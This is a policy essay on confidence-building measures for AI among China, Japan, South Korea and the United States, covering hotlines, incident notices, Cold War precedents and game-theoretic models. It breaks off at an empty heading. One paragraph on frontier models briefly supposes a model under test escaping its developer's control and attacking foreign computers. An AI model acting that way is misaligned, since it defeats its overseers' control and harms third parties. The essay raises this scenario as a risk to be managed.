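# AI confidence-building measures for Northeast Asia

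## What confidence-building measures are and what Northeast Asia lacks

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that a state takes to inform or warn its rivals, or to restrain itself, so that they do not misread its actions. Examples include a telephone line between two defence ministries and a notice, sent weeks ahead, of a large military exercise. Diplomats adopted the term in the 1970s, when the Cold War blocs in Europe first agreed on a set of such measures, and governments have since applied the idea to cyberspace, outer space and biology. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer field for CBMs. In Northeast Asia, they would need agreement among China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, which have no regional security organisation of the kind that Europe built.

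### Types of measure, and the line with arms control

The United Nations' disarmament office defines confidence-building measures (CBMs) as "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation", to lower military tension and to build trust. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas starts from that definition and adds that a CBM need not address the root cause of a conflict. For example, two governments can disagree about Taiwan for decades and still agree on which officials will answer calls between them.

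Most confidence-building measures belong to one of five types. Communication measures keep a channel open between named people. Information measures supply facts at regular intervals. The UN, for example, has had a system since 1981 for governments to report their military spending. Notification measures alert other states to a particular event. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other before test-firing long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Restraint measures rule out some conduct, such as holding a very large exercise without announcing it long in advance. Observation measures let outsiders see activities or sites for themselves, as when a government invites foreign officers to watch manoeuvres or foreign experts to visit a rocket launch site. According to Puscas, states have promoted restraint measures least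 often in multilateral talks.

Writers on arms control disagree about whether it includes CBMs. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who developed much of Cold War arms control theory, counted as arms control "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Santoro and Pomper (2023) quote this definition in *Charting a Roadmap for Multiparty Confidence and Security Building Measures, Risk Reduction*, and under it a hotline is arms control. For AI, a narrower definition is more useful, in which arms control caps or cuts weapons and CBMs do not. A treaty limiting each side's missile launchers is then arms control, while a rule against large unannounced exercises is a CBM because each side keeps all its weapons. Similarly, a ceiling on the computing power a state may use to train military AI would be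 arms control, while a promise to report an accident with such a system would be a CBM.

Governments also disagree about what CBMs are for. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the Non-Aligned Movement and others insisted that CBMs must not substitute for a binding treaty. Britain argued in 2023 that a treaty could not reduce risk by itself, and that states would need CBMs to implement one. Puscas observes that each government's view of CBMs matched its existing position on the treaty.

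### Four candidates for AI

A *hotline* is a permanent link between named offices of two governments for urgent messages. The model is the one Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It had one wire and one radio telegraph circuit, and both governments used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

*Incident notification* means telling another government about an accident, theft, misuse or loss of control, under agreed thresholds and formats. The Biological Weapons Convention offers a precedent. Its members have agreed to exchange information on outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins, which can help a neighbour tell a natural epidemic from a laboratory leak.

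*Evaluation sharing* is the exchange of methods or results from tests of what an AI model can do and how safely it behaves. One measure Puscas puts forward for discussion is a mild form of this, in which governments voluntarily publish best practices and lessons learned in testing AI. For example, a government could describe how it checks whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, but keep the model's score secret.

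A *military AI declaration* is a public, non-binding statement of how a state will or will not use AI in its armed forces. In 2019 the governmental experts who meet in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons adopted eleven guiding principles of this sort. The principles apply only to autonomous weapons, so they do not cover software that sorts intelligence for a human commander.

### Two kinds of danger

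These measures would have to deal with two rather different problems, and a tool that suits one may be useless for the other.

One risk is an accident or misreading that involves military AI. In *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, an article in a 2026 outlook on regional security, Ariga describes what would probably happen today if sensors detected a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula. The warning would pass from ground and space sensors through automated processing, then software that combines the signals, then data links and command networks, before reaching a person. Each layer saves time but is also a place where something can break or an intruder can get in.

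Ariga says such a chain makes a crisis harder to manage in three ways. First, it shortens the time for decisions in a region where missile flights across the Taiwan Strait or the Korean Peninsula last minutes, and an officer who sees an urgent machine-generated alert may act before anyone has verified it. Second, it makes data harder to trust, because commanders may be unable to tell whether an odd signal comes from a fault, the weather or an enemy. Third, it lets disruption and conflict spread. An intrusion into a satellite ground station can disturb missile-warning data, and a small clash at sea can bring cyber retaliation against command networks. Ariga does not claim that AI has overturned deterrence, and notes a gap between how the systems perform in demonstrations and in battle. The argument is based on how the systems connect and what governments expect of them, rather than on a case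 in which AI started a clash.

The other danger comes from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build many of them, so an incident may begin without any military involvement. Thieves could copy a model from a company in one country and use it to shut down hospitals in another, or a model under test could escape its developer's control and attack foreign computers. The developer may not notice for days. Its government may find out even later, and would have reasons to keep quiet. The victim's government would see an attack from a rival's territory and have to guess whether the rival ordered it.

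At that point a frontier-model incident can lead to a military misreading, which is one reason to treat the two together. They differ, though, in how much time they leave for a response. A misread missile warning leaves minutes, so only a line that somebody answers at once is useful. After a model is stolen, there is time for a written notice, provided the two governments have agreed beforehand what counts as serious and what the notice should contain. Declarations mainly address the military problem, while evaluation sharing mainly addresses frontier models, because it gives officials on both sides some common idea of what a given model could do if it got out of its developer's control.

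### How the four governments stand to one another

The United States has separate defence treaties with Japan and South Korea. Japan and South Korea have no alliance with each other, and China is outside both American alliances.

This layout goes back to the early Cold War. In Europe, Washington worked through NATO, a collective alliance whose members had to consult one another. In Asia, it signed separate treaties, an arrangement that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles likened to a hub and its spokes. According to Santoro and Pomper's volume, Washington wanted control because it feared that anti-communist leaders in the region might drag it into wars it did not want. As a result, the habit of strategic dialogue never formed. It did not form between Washington and Beijing either. The volume reports that, up to 2023, China had joined unofficial talks on nuclear weapons but had consistently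 turned down American invitations to official ones, arguing that the stronger nuclear power would use them to outmanoeuvre the weaker.

Japan and South Korea have since moved closer together. In December 2023 they and the United States began sharing data on North Korean missile launches in real time, and the three countries now hold an annual joint exercise, Freedom Edge. In 2025 Tokyo and Seoul agreed to pursue joint work on defence technology, including AI. At the end of October 2026 the three foreign ministers met in Atlanta, where they took a common position on North Korea and on peace in the Taiwan Strait, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korean, US, Japanese FMs reaffirm 'resolute commitment' to complete denuclearization* (2026). These steps build confidence among partners, but a CBM in the proper sense has to involve a rival, which in this case is China.

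Relations between Beijing and Tokyo are very bad. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a parliamentary committee that a Taiwan contingency "could constitute" a survival-threatening situation for Japan, the legal condition under which the country may use force in collective self-defence. China demanded that she withdraw the remark, restricted exports of rare earths and urged its citizens not to visit Japan. A year later, Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency, reported in *1 Year On, Hopes Fading for Early Japan-China Summit* (2026) that neither side had given way. Takaichi then attended the Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026 but did not meet President Xi Jinping one-on-one. Her only bilateral meeting there was half an hour with Vladimir Putin, according to The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026).

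Also in Shenzhen, on 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi and Putin held the first summit of their three countries. Tokyo worries that the format may become regular, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Wary of U.S., Russia, China Holding Regular Summits* (2026), and one Japanese official expressed relief that the leaders had decided "nothing major". Washington and Beijing could quickly agree on a good deal about AI between themselves, but an agreement made without Japan would reduce their suspicion of each other while increasing Japan's. A measure that depends on Xi and Takaichi meeting may be delayed for a long time.

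### What an institution adds

A hotline can run on two offices and a cable. Most other measures need upkeep, and an institution can supply it in four ways.

A confidence-building measure can have a *secretariat*, staff who receive notices, pass them on, keep the contact list current and follow up on missing information. The biological weapons reports show why this is useful. Puscas finds them scant and inconsistent, and some of them wrong, at times merely because officials were in a hurry or two agencies failed to coordinate. A good secretariat could catch such errors. It could do much less about states' unwillingness to report, which Puscas regards as the bigger and more persistent cause of poor reporting.

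A *meeting calendar* makes contact the default, so a government's absence is visible. European states arranged for their cyber experts to meet at least three times a year. A *complaint procedure* entitles a worried government to ask what a neighbour is doing and obliges the neighbour to answer. The European security conference and its successor organisation have one for unusual military activity, along with a yearly meeting on compliance. A *record* of several years of notices lets an analyst tell a new pattern from an old one. In 2013, a UN expert group on outer space recommended that states ask of every measure who should carry it out and who will be able to confirm that they did. Where no common body exists, each government has to rely on its own intelligence for that confirmation.

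How far CBMs need a regional home is debatable. When Puscas's institute brought together diplomats from all the UN's regional groups in May 2024, some pointed out that cyber measures had worked well at regional level, while others warned that small groups would settle on local understandings of risk that nobody could later merge. Northeast Asia is badly placed on either view. *Enhancing the Northeast Asia Regional Security Eco-System* (DuBois, Panda and Dalton, 2022) describes a region with few multilateral venues for diplomacy or crisis management. The region has had plenty of hotlines, though. *Policymakers and Experts Endorse Recommendations for Security Cooperation* counts more than thirty between North and South Korea alone, and says that governments often cut such lines when they need them most. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) drew up this statement after a project in 2021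 and 2022, and former ministers and scholars signed it. A regional institution would not stop governments from cutting hotlines, but it would still give them other meetings where they could talk.

### Three bodies that come close

The Six-Party Talks came closest in membership to a regional security body. From 2003 to 2009, China, Japan, the two Koreas, Russia and the United States met in Beijing to try to end North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. In 2007 they set up a working group, chaired by Russia, on a peace and security mechanism for Northeast Asia, and for a while it seemed that this might lead to a permanent body. But the talks had no permanent staff and only one purpose. When North Korea walked out in April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, the working group stalled too. The six have not reconvened. In 2026, diplomacy is focused on resuming talks between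 Washington and Pyongyang, with South Korea as self-described "pacemaker", according to The Korea Times' *Top diplomats of S. Korea, US, Japan to discuss N. Korea* (2026).

The ASEAN Regional Forum is still active and has a suitable formal mandate. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) founded it in 1994 for security dialogue, with confidence-building as the first stage and preventive diplomacy to follow. All four governments belong, as do Russia and North Korea. Since 2009 it has also held a yearly meeting on nonproliferation and disarmament. Its weakness is that it works by consensus among more than two dozen participants, under a Southeast Asian chair, and has no procedure for one member to call another to account. When the foreign ministers met in Manila in July 2026, North Korea stayed away for the second year running. Park (2026), in *S. Korea, US, Japan FMs reaffirm denuclearization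 of Korean Peninsula in Philippines*, notes that this is the only regional security forum Pyongyang has ever joined. The American, Japanese and South Korean ministers met separately while they were there. The forum is useful for such side meetings and could probably host a discussion of AI incidents, but it is not set up to handle one within hours.

The third body, the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat, has an office in Seoul, which China, Japan and South Korea opened in 2011 and fund in equal shares. The United States is not a member. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Trilateral Cooperation Secretariat* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2010) gives the staff the job of supporting the three countries' summits and ministerial meetings, looking for joint projects, writing progress reports, keeping a database and doing research. These functions do not include military matters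 or complaints. The three foreign ministers supervise the secretariat and its board decides by consensus, so it can hardly move faster than the relationship between Beijing and Tokyo allows.

Still, the secretariat's archives are inviolable, and it may send sealed bags with the same protection as diplomatic ones, which is roughly what a clearing house for confidential notices would need. Its staff may also propose new projects for ministers to adopt, and the three governments can amend the agreement in writing. A new team led by Tatsushi Nishioka of Japan, with a South Korean and a Chinese deputy, took over in September 2026 for a term that runs to August 2029. The Korea Herald's *FM Cho calls for stronger S. Korea-China-Japan cooperation for regional peace* (2026) reports that South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Hyun, asked them to serve as a platform for communication among the three countries.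 It is unclear whether Beijing or Tokyo wants such a platform for anything as sensitive as AI.

Unofficial talks such as the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue bring experts and officials together in a private capacity, but the participants cannot receive a notice on a government's behalf.

### North Korea, Russia and Taiwan

North Korea, Russia and Taiwan are not among the four, and each can upset what the four arrange.

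North Korea's frequent missile tests regularly cause alarms that AI-assisted warning systems have to sort, so a notification scheme without Pyongyang would leave a large share of them unexplained. Including North Korea would be difficult. Choi, a risk adviser in Seoul who wrote for the volume by DuBois and colleagues, observes that North Korea, as a nuclear power, often prefers to discuss military limits with Washington and not with Seoul. It has also drawn closer to China and Russia. Kim Jong-un visited China in the autumn of 2026, and his foreign minister had promised in Moscow, shortly before the Manila meeting, to expand cooperation with Russia. Moscow therefore has influence in Pyongyang and, since Shenzhen, has also had a seat at a summit with Washington and Beijing.

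Taiwan is the hardest case. Beijing and Tokyo fell out over it, and the strait is one of the two places where Ariga expects faster machines to leave people the least time to think. Taiwan is outside the American alliance frameworks in the region, so, as Ariga points out, it has no formal multilateral mechanism for dealing with the risks of new military technology. If a Taiwanese system malfunctioned during a crisis, Taipei would have no agreed multilateral channel for explaining it.

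## Theory: why rivals would keep a measure nobody enforces

No court or regional body could punish China, Japan, South Korea or the United States for ignoring a confidence-building measure. A government that answers the hotline, or admits that thieves have copied one of its AI models, does so because it expects to benefit. Whether it does benefit depends on how much both sides fear an accident, how often they deal with each other, what outsiders can see, and whether the step is less of a burden for an honest government than for a dishonest one.

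### Why a state might comply

Fear of accidents is the most basic motive. Two governments may each be ready to fight over Taiwan and still not want a software fault to start the war. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Horowitz and Scharre for the think tank CNAS, bases its case for AI measures on this common interest. They think the ideal rule enforces itself, because breaking it hurts whoever breaks it. For example, an army that refuses to take prisoners soon faces enemies who fight to the death.

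New technology can lead rivals to abandon a rule they had kept without enforcement. Under the old law of naval prizes, a warship that seized a merchant ship had to provide for the crew's safety. A submarine could comply only by surfacing, where it was an easy target, and in the First World War the rule gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule about AI would probably come under the same strain once fighting began, so it is likely to be most useful in peacetime and early in a crisis.

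Governments also have reason to keep an unenforced measure because they will deal with each other again, and if one withholds a notice, the other can withhold the next. This threat only works if contact is frequent enough for a lapse to have consequences. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing have kept dialogues going when the meetings were regular, the scope was narrow and both sides saw some value in them. An emergency line for AI might carry only one serious call in five years, too little for either side to learn from. Routine exchanges about small matters would give both more practice.

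Concern for its reputation can persuade a state to keep a measure even when its rival cannot retaliate. According to Puscas, governments that abruptly dropped long-standing voluntary reporting, for instance on nuclear activities, met stern political reactions. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, add that prestige is also a motive, since China wants other countries, especially developing ones, to recognise it as a responsible great power. But reputation protects only commitments that others can see being broken, such as a public declaration. If a state never sent a confidential report, perhaps nobody would notice.

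The last motive is to show good intentions by doing something that a state with bad ones would avoid. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that such a signal need not cost an honest sender anything, as long as it would cost a dishonest one. For CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) sort costly signals into four kinds and apply them to AI:

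- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start, for example by building large testing facilities.
- *Instalment costs* fall due later, as with continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips.
- *Reducible costs* are also paid at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is one example.

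Yoder argues that reassuring a rival is harder than making a threat believable. The steps that would reassure a rival often leave even an honest state more vulnerable, so honest states hold back and start to look like dishonest ones. Kai He (2025), in *US–China Reassurance*, warns of political risks too, since the rival may see reassurance as weakness and the public at home may see it as appeasement.

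### A model of one notice

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how these motives combine. Suppose that an AI-guided naval drone malfunctions and enters a rival's waters. Its owner can notify the rival or say nothing. Notifying pays if

*a* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *a* is the chance that the rival answers and believes the message, *q* is the chance that it would otherwise mistake the intrusion for an attack, *L* is the loss that would follow, and *c* is the cost of disclosure. That cost might include embarrassment and whatever the notice gives away about the drone.

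Let *q* be 0.02, *L* 1,000 and *c* 8. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to answer and believe, notifying has an expected benefit of 18, which exceeds *c*. If the rival is only 30 per cent likely to do so, the expected benefit is 6 and the owner is better off staying silent. The break-even value of *a* is *c* / (*q* × *L*) = 8 / 20 = 0.4.

In this illustration, the owner can gain by sending the notice even if it thinks the rival probably won't believe it, provided *a* is above 40 per cent. Below that, the owner sends nothing, so the rival never learns that the owner's notices are honest, and *a* stays low. A rival that leaves its hotline unanswered also keeps *a* low. Governments can raise *a*, for instance by staffing the line and testing it every week, or lower *c* with a standard form that asks for few technical details. If *q* is 0.008 or less, though, the owner never gains by notifying,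 even when the rival is certain to believe the message.

The model assumes that a disbelieved notice does no harm, but a suspicious rival might take it for a cover story. If that harm came to 5 on the same scale, the break-even value would rise from 0.4 to 0.52. The model also treats *q* as fixed, although silence looks more suspicious once notices become routine. If that doubled *q* to 0.04, the break-even value would fall to 0.2. The best argument for reporting small incidents is that the habit makes reporting big ones more worthwhile. The model also omits any effect on later dealings or reputation, and the possibility that the government does not know about the accident. Finally, it assumes that the sender is honest, an assumption critics of CBMs often do not share.

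### Testing the objections

Desjardins's *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) argues that diplomats have oversold these measures, and that they take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing rivalry and can fail as easily. Four more specific criticisms matter for AI.

CBMs may be *cheap talk*, since any government can sign a declaration, or phone a rival and describe an attack as an accident. A small survey by Puscas, in which delegates at a May 2024 workshop scored proposals from 1 to 4, suggests that states prefer measures that commit them to less. A public promise to write a national AI strategy averaged 3.7 for political acceptability and 3.3 for impact, while agreed principles for high-risk uses of AI averaged 3.2 and 3.6. The group was not representative, but signalling theory would predict this pattern.

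The complaint is strongest against declarations about things that outsiders cannot check. CNAS defends one of these, a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, by arguing that cheating would do the other parties little harm, because most states would sign only if they already intended to comply. That is reasonable, but it also means that the pledge would change little. The complaint applies less to notices, because if a government says that its stray drone will turn back within the hour, the neighbour can watch whether it does.

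A second complaint is that CBMs can give *false reassurance*. Puscas notes that under the Biological Weapons Convention, a government may declare that little has changed while its biotechnology industry advances rapidly. CNAS raises a similar worry about a code of conduct for military AI, which is that a country that held back because it believed its rivals were holding back too would be exposed if they cheated. Democracies might suffer most, since they are more likely to keep the agreements they sign. How serious this is depends on what the receiving state gives up. CBMs do not cap weapons, so a deceived government still has its forces and its own intelligence. The main danger is that officials begin to treat the absence of a notice as proof that nothing has happened.

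The third is that a safety net *frees states to take more risks*. A commander who expects a phone call to settle any trouble may send drones closer to the other side's ships, and Beijing has long had a related objection to American crisis channels. The border between China and India offers some evidence. In a 1996 agreement, the two governments promised not to open fire within two kilometres of the line between their forces. When their troops fought a deadly clash there in 2020, they generally did not use firearms, even though nobody enforced the agreement. Both CNAS and Kai He credit the agreed norms with limiting the violence. But soldiers may also have been readier to brawl because they did not expect anyone to shoot, and one case cannot settle that. The risk is probably greatest with a hotline alone, and smaller when the governments also agree on how close their forces may come to each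 other.

The fourth complaint, about *intelligence collection*, has the most theory behind it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arming is so expensive, because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Often no level of monitoring does both. Most CBMs avoid the worst of this problem because they have no weapons limit to verify, but some still reveal sensitive information. A hotline gives away almost nothing, while an incident notice can expose a fault, and sharing evaluations may teach a rival what to look for.

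*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) objects more broadly that China and Russia want to overturn the status quo and so have no interest in stability as Washington defines it. Even if this is right, it is a stronger objection to arms limits than to CBMs, because a government that plans to change the regional order still wants to decide when to act rather than be forced to by a malfunction. The objection does apply to CBMs where a state benefits from keeping its neighbours uncertain, because that state will see clarity itself as a concession.

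### Does trust have to come first?

Specialists disagree about whether CBMs create trust or require it. Miall and Shibata (2020) argue in *Open Hearts, Open Minds* that CBMs can come first. Rivals must talk, they write, "but mutual trust is not a precondition", since the point of a CBM is to open possibilities while states are still suspicious. They cite Europe's Stockholm talks, which opened in 1984 when East-West relations were poor. Yet they also say that the process was moribund until political will changed, above all in Moscow. Japan and China agreed in 2012 to set up a hotline, then shelved it in a dispute over islands. Miall and Shibata concede that this case suggests political relations may have to improve first.

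Part of the dispute is about what trust means, and Miall and Shibata review several positions. John Mearsheimer, a realist, thinks states can never be sure enough of each other's intentions to trust much. Andrew Kydd thinks they can build a limited, calculating trust through costly signals. Nicholas Wheeler puts more weight on leaders meeting face to face, as Reagan and Gorbachev did in Geneva in 1985. A hotline doesn't require the deeper kinds of trust. An article in China-US Focus says the aim of AI cooperation is "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), experts would first exchange information regularly, and the two governments would discuss red lines only after this had restored a minimum of trust.

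How much trust a measure needs depends on what a state loses if the other side lets it down. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) gives a threshold from game theory. Suppose that each state gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A state that cooperates alone loses *ℓ*, and the one that takes advantage of it gains *g*, which is less than 1. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will cooperate exceeds

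*ℓ* / (1 + *ℓ* − *g*)

With *g* at 0.5, a loss of 0.1 puts the threshold at about 17 per cent, and a loss of 2 puts it at 80 per cent. A government usually loses little if a call goes unanswered, so a hotline can start between governments that distrust each other. A government loses more if it hands over sensitive test results and gets nothing back, so evaluation sharing probably needs some trust first, at least when it goes beyond publishing general methods.

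This theory does not explain the failure of 2012, when the political difficulty of being seen to cooperate was a bigger obstacle than the risk of betrayal. Xi and Takaichi face the same difficulty now, which favours measures that officials can run without their leaders' involvement.

### Regulating behaviour instead of weapons

Kühn and Williams propose what they call behavioural arms control. States would agree informally on which military actions are too dangerous, without addressing how many weapons each side has. They could do this through joint statements or separate but coordinated promises, and countries without nuclear weapons could take part. The discouraged actions would include attacking early-warning satellites at the start of a crisis, launching cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids, and delegating certain nuclear command decisions to AI without human oversight.

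Behavioural rules have two advantages in Northeast Asia. They do not limit nuclear forces, and China rejects such limits on its own forces as long as the United States has more weapons. They also suit software better than counting does. CNAS points out that a foreign navy cannot inspect the code inside a drone but can see how the drone behaves, and its report proposes an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems based on this idea.

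Kühn and Williams admit, however, that the central difficulty is who decides which behaviour is responsible, because the United States and its allies have led most of the recent initiatives and informal rules tend to favour the powerful. They also doubt whether Beijing is interested, and warn that allies such as South Korea might suspect China of using a deal with Washington to divide them. Japan's unease about great-power summits suggests that it would share this suspicion.

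Behavioural rules are also limited by what rivals can detect. They help more with military encounters than with frontier-model accidents, because a government can check on radar whether a drone kept its distance but may not be able to tell whether a rival ordered an intrusion by a frontier model. In that case it depends on being told.

### What is harder with AI

States cannot count software the way they count missiles. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and a fighter pilot can tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. But a model is a file that its owner can copy, and an update can change how a weapon behaves without altering its appearance. CNAS suggests that militaries could mark autonomous systems with lights or radio signals. These markings would be optional, so they would be believable only if states had strong reasons to use them truthfully. Governments also have not agreed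 on what counts as AI, but this need not prevent them from agreeing on CBMs. Puscas notes that states developed CBMs for outer space without defining a space weapon. States could likewise agree to report incidents based on their effects, such as damage to a foreign network, whatever kind of software caused them.

*Capability changes quickly.* Critics of the reporting forms under the Biological Weapons Convention have complained that scientific advances may make the forms outdated, and AI moves faster than biology. A shared evaluation describes one version of a model and may be out of date within months. Rapid change also weakens promises. Yoder argues that a rising state's good behaviour reveals little about its intentions, because it may be cooperating only until it is stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models an extreme case, in which a state may soon gain a decisive strategic advantage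 from AI and wants to convince its rival that it would not use the advantage to override the rival's sovereignty. Otherwise, the rival may start a preventive conflict out of fear. A declaration made before the state has the advantage is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

Private firms hold the information that governments would need to share. A navy knows where its ships are, but a government depends on the developer to report a stolen model. CSET points out that companies' interests can differ from those of the state where they are based. A firm that fears lawsuits or a falling share price may stay silent, leaving its government with nothing to pass on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes partnerships between leading AI companies and defence contractors, so a fault in a commercial model may also be a military secret. Any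 notification scheme would need domestic rules that require firms to tell their own government first, and quickly.

*Disclosure can reveal a weakness.* Notice of a missile test gives away little that foreign sensors would not pick up anyway. Notice of an AI failure may show a rival how to cause the failure again before engineers have fixed it. Sharing good testing methods, on the other hand, could make the rival's weapons more reliable. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a country should worry more about an adversary's AI that works well or one that causes accidents. Governments could reduce the risk from incident notices by limiting the first message to what the system had done, where it was and what its owner was doing to stop it, without explaining how it had failed.

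## Case histories: which Cold War measures lasted

Between 1963 and 1988, Washington and Moscow agreed on five confidence-building measures that no outside body could enforce. All five were still in force in 2026, after the last treaty limiting the two sides' strategic weapons expired. European governments set up a more ambitious system, with inspections, observation flights and a standing organisation in Vienna, but much of that system has stopped working. The contrast is mildly encouraging for Northeast Asia, which has no such organisation, though it is hard to say exactly why one set of measures lasted better than the other.

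### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took half a day to arrive, and Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw his missiles. The United States proposed a direct link on 12 December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two signed a memorandum on 20 June, while their other arms control talks were stalled (Miller 2020).

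According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the memorandum required each government to do little more than keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. FAS's *Hotline* records that Washington wanted to keep the line for emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, but saw no need to list them in advance. The American terminal was a set of teletype machines in the Pentagon, not a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hasty mistranslation.

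The Washington–Moscow hotline's early cable was fragile. According to Crypto Museum, a Finnish farmer cut it with a bulldozer. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. The two governments later added satellite links, fax machines and, in 2007, email. Operators have tested the line every hour since it opened, according to *In Case of Emergency*, a history published for the hotline's fiftieth anniversary.

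Leaders have used the hotline far less. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the carrier aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. No complete public count of such messages seems to exist. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said that the secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use at the time. The hotline's survival is therefore better evidence that it has been well maintained than that leaders have communicated well through it.

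### Nuclear accidents, 1971

The Accidents Measures Agreement came out of the first strategic arms talks. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a 2026 study by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues for the Pacific Forum research institute, describes what each side wanted. Moscow proposed safeguards against unauthorised launches, restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft, and joint action if a third country attacked. Washington wanted only notices, and the final text is closer to the American position.

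Each government must tell the other at once about an accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. It must also report unexplained missile incidents and interference with missile-warning systems, and give notice before launching any missile beyond its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages go over the hotline. The agreement created no office of its own, and neither government publishes a count of the notices.

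This measure is the closest Cold War precedent for AI incident notification because it requires a government to report its own accidents. The lack of information about its use is therefore unfortunate. It may mean that few accidents of the kind it covers occurred, or that governments did not report some of them.

India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 2007, but it covers only accidents involving nuclear weapons. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. The two countries' launch-notification agreement did not cover cruise missiles, and no rule clearly obliged India to explain the launch, although it had the means to do so within minutes. According to Alberque and colleagues, India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later, at a press conference.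 Some Pakistani leaders still believe the launch was deliberate.

### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going navy, and its ships began to meet American ships in the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Mediterranean. Crews on both sides "shouldered" each other's ships, flew low over them and shone lights at their bridges. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed while making low passes near the carrier USS Essex off Norway. The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, but the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972 after just two rounds of talks.

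Suppose that a Soviet destroyer is following an American carrier. The agreement applies before, during and after the encounter.

If the carrier group plans to fire missiles, it must announce the danger area three to five days ahead through the usual notices to pilots and sailors, but it need not say why the area is dangerous.

Once the ships are close, they signal what they are doing with the international code and a special table of signals. One signal means that a ship is towing survey equipment. The destroyer may watch the carrier but must stay far enough away not to embarrass or endanger it. The agreement sets no minimum distance, so the captain has to judge how far is enough.

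The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says that prohibited manoeuvres include interfering with the other side's formations, simulating attacks on its ships, launching objects towards them and shining lights at their bridges. In practice, a crew should not point its guns or missile launchers at a ship it is only watching.

Under the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), if ships collide or one captain thinks the other broke the rules, the navies handle the complaint directly through the naval attachés in Washington and Moscow. Officers from both navies meet once a year to review the cases and discuss improvements. The US Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) describes the July 2019 meeting in Washington as a professional discussion. Alberque and colleagues count only three missed years, 1994, 2004 and 2014, and suggest that the agreement has survived because the two navies negotiated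 it and run it themselves, at some distance from politics.

The effect of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is hard to measure because the US Navy has not published a full yearly series of incidents. Scholars usually quote figures from Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, which gives more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones in the year to June 1983. Taken at face value, that is a fall of about 60 per cent.

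The two categories may not match, though, and neither figure is adjusted for how often the ships met. If the fleets had spent fewer days close together, incidents would have fallen under any rules. Incidents may also have fallen because relations improved in the early 1970s, the war in Vietnam ended, and Soviet captains gained experience at sea. But 1983 was one of the tensest years of the Cold War, and the Soviet navy was larger than in 1968, so better relations cannot easily explain that year's low figure. The agreement probably reduced incidents, but nobody can say by how much.

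The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not stop deliberate provocation. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. The two navies held their review in Moscow eight weeks later. *Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime*, from CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, judges the agreement largely successful after four decades, despite deficiencies. That judgment is fair if success means fewer accidents and a regular forum for complaints.

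Many other navies have copied the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Japan signed a similar agreement with Russia in 1993, and South Korea signed one with Russia in 1994. The United States and China chose a looser consultation agreement in 1998.

### Risk reduction centres and launch notices, 1987 and 1988

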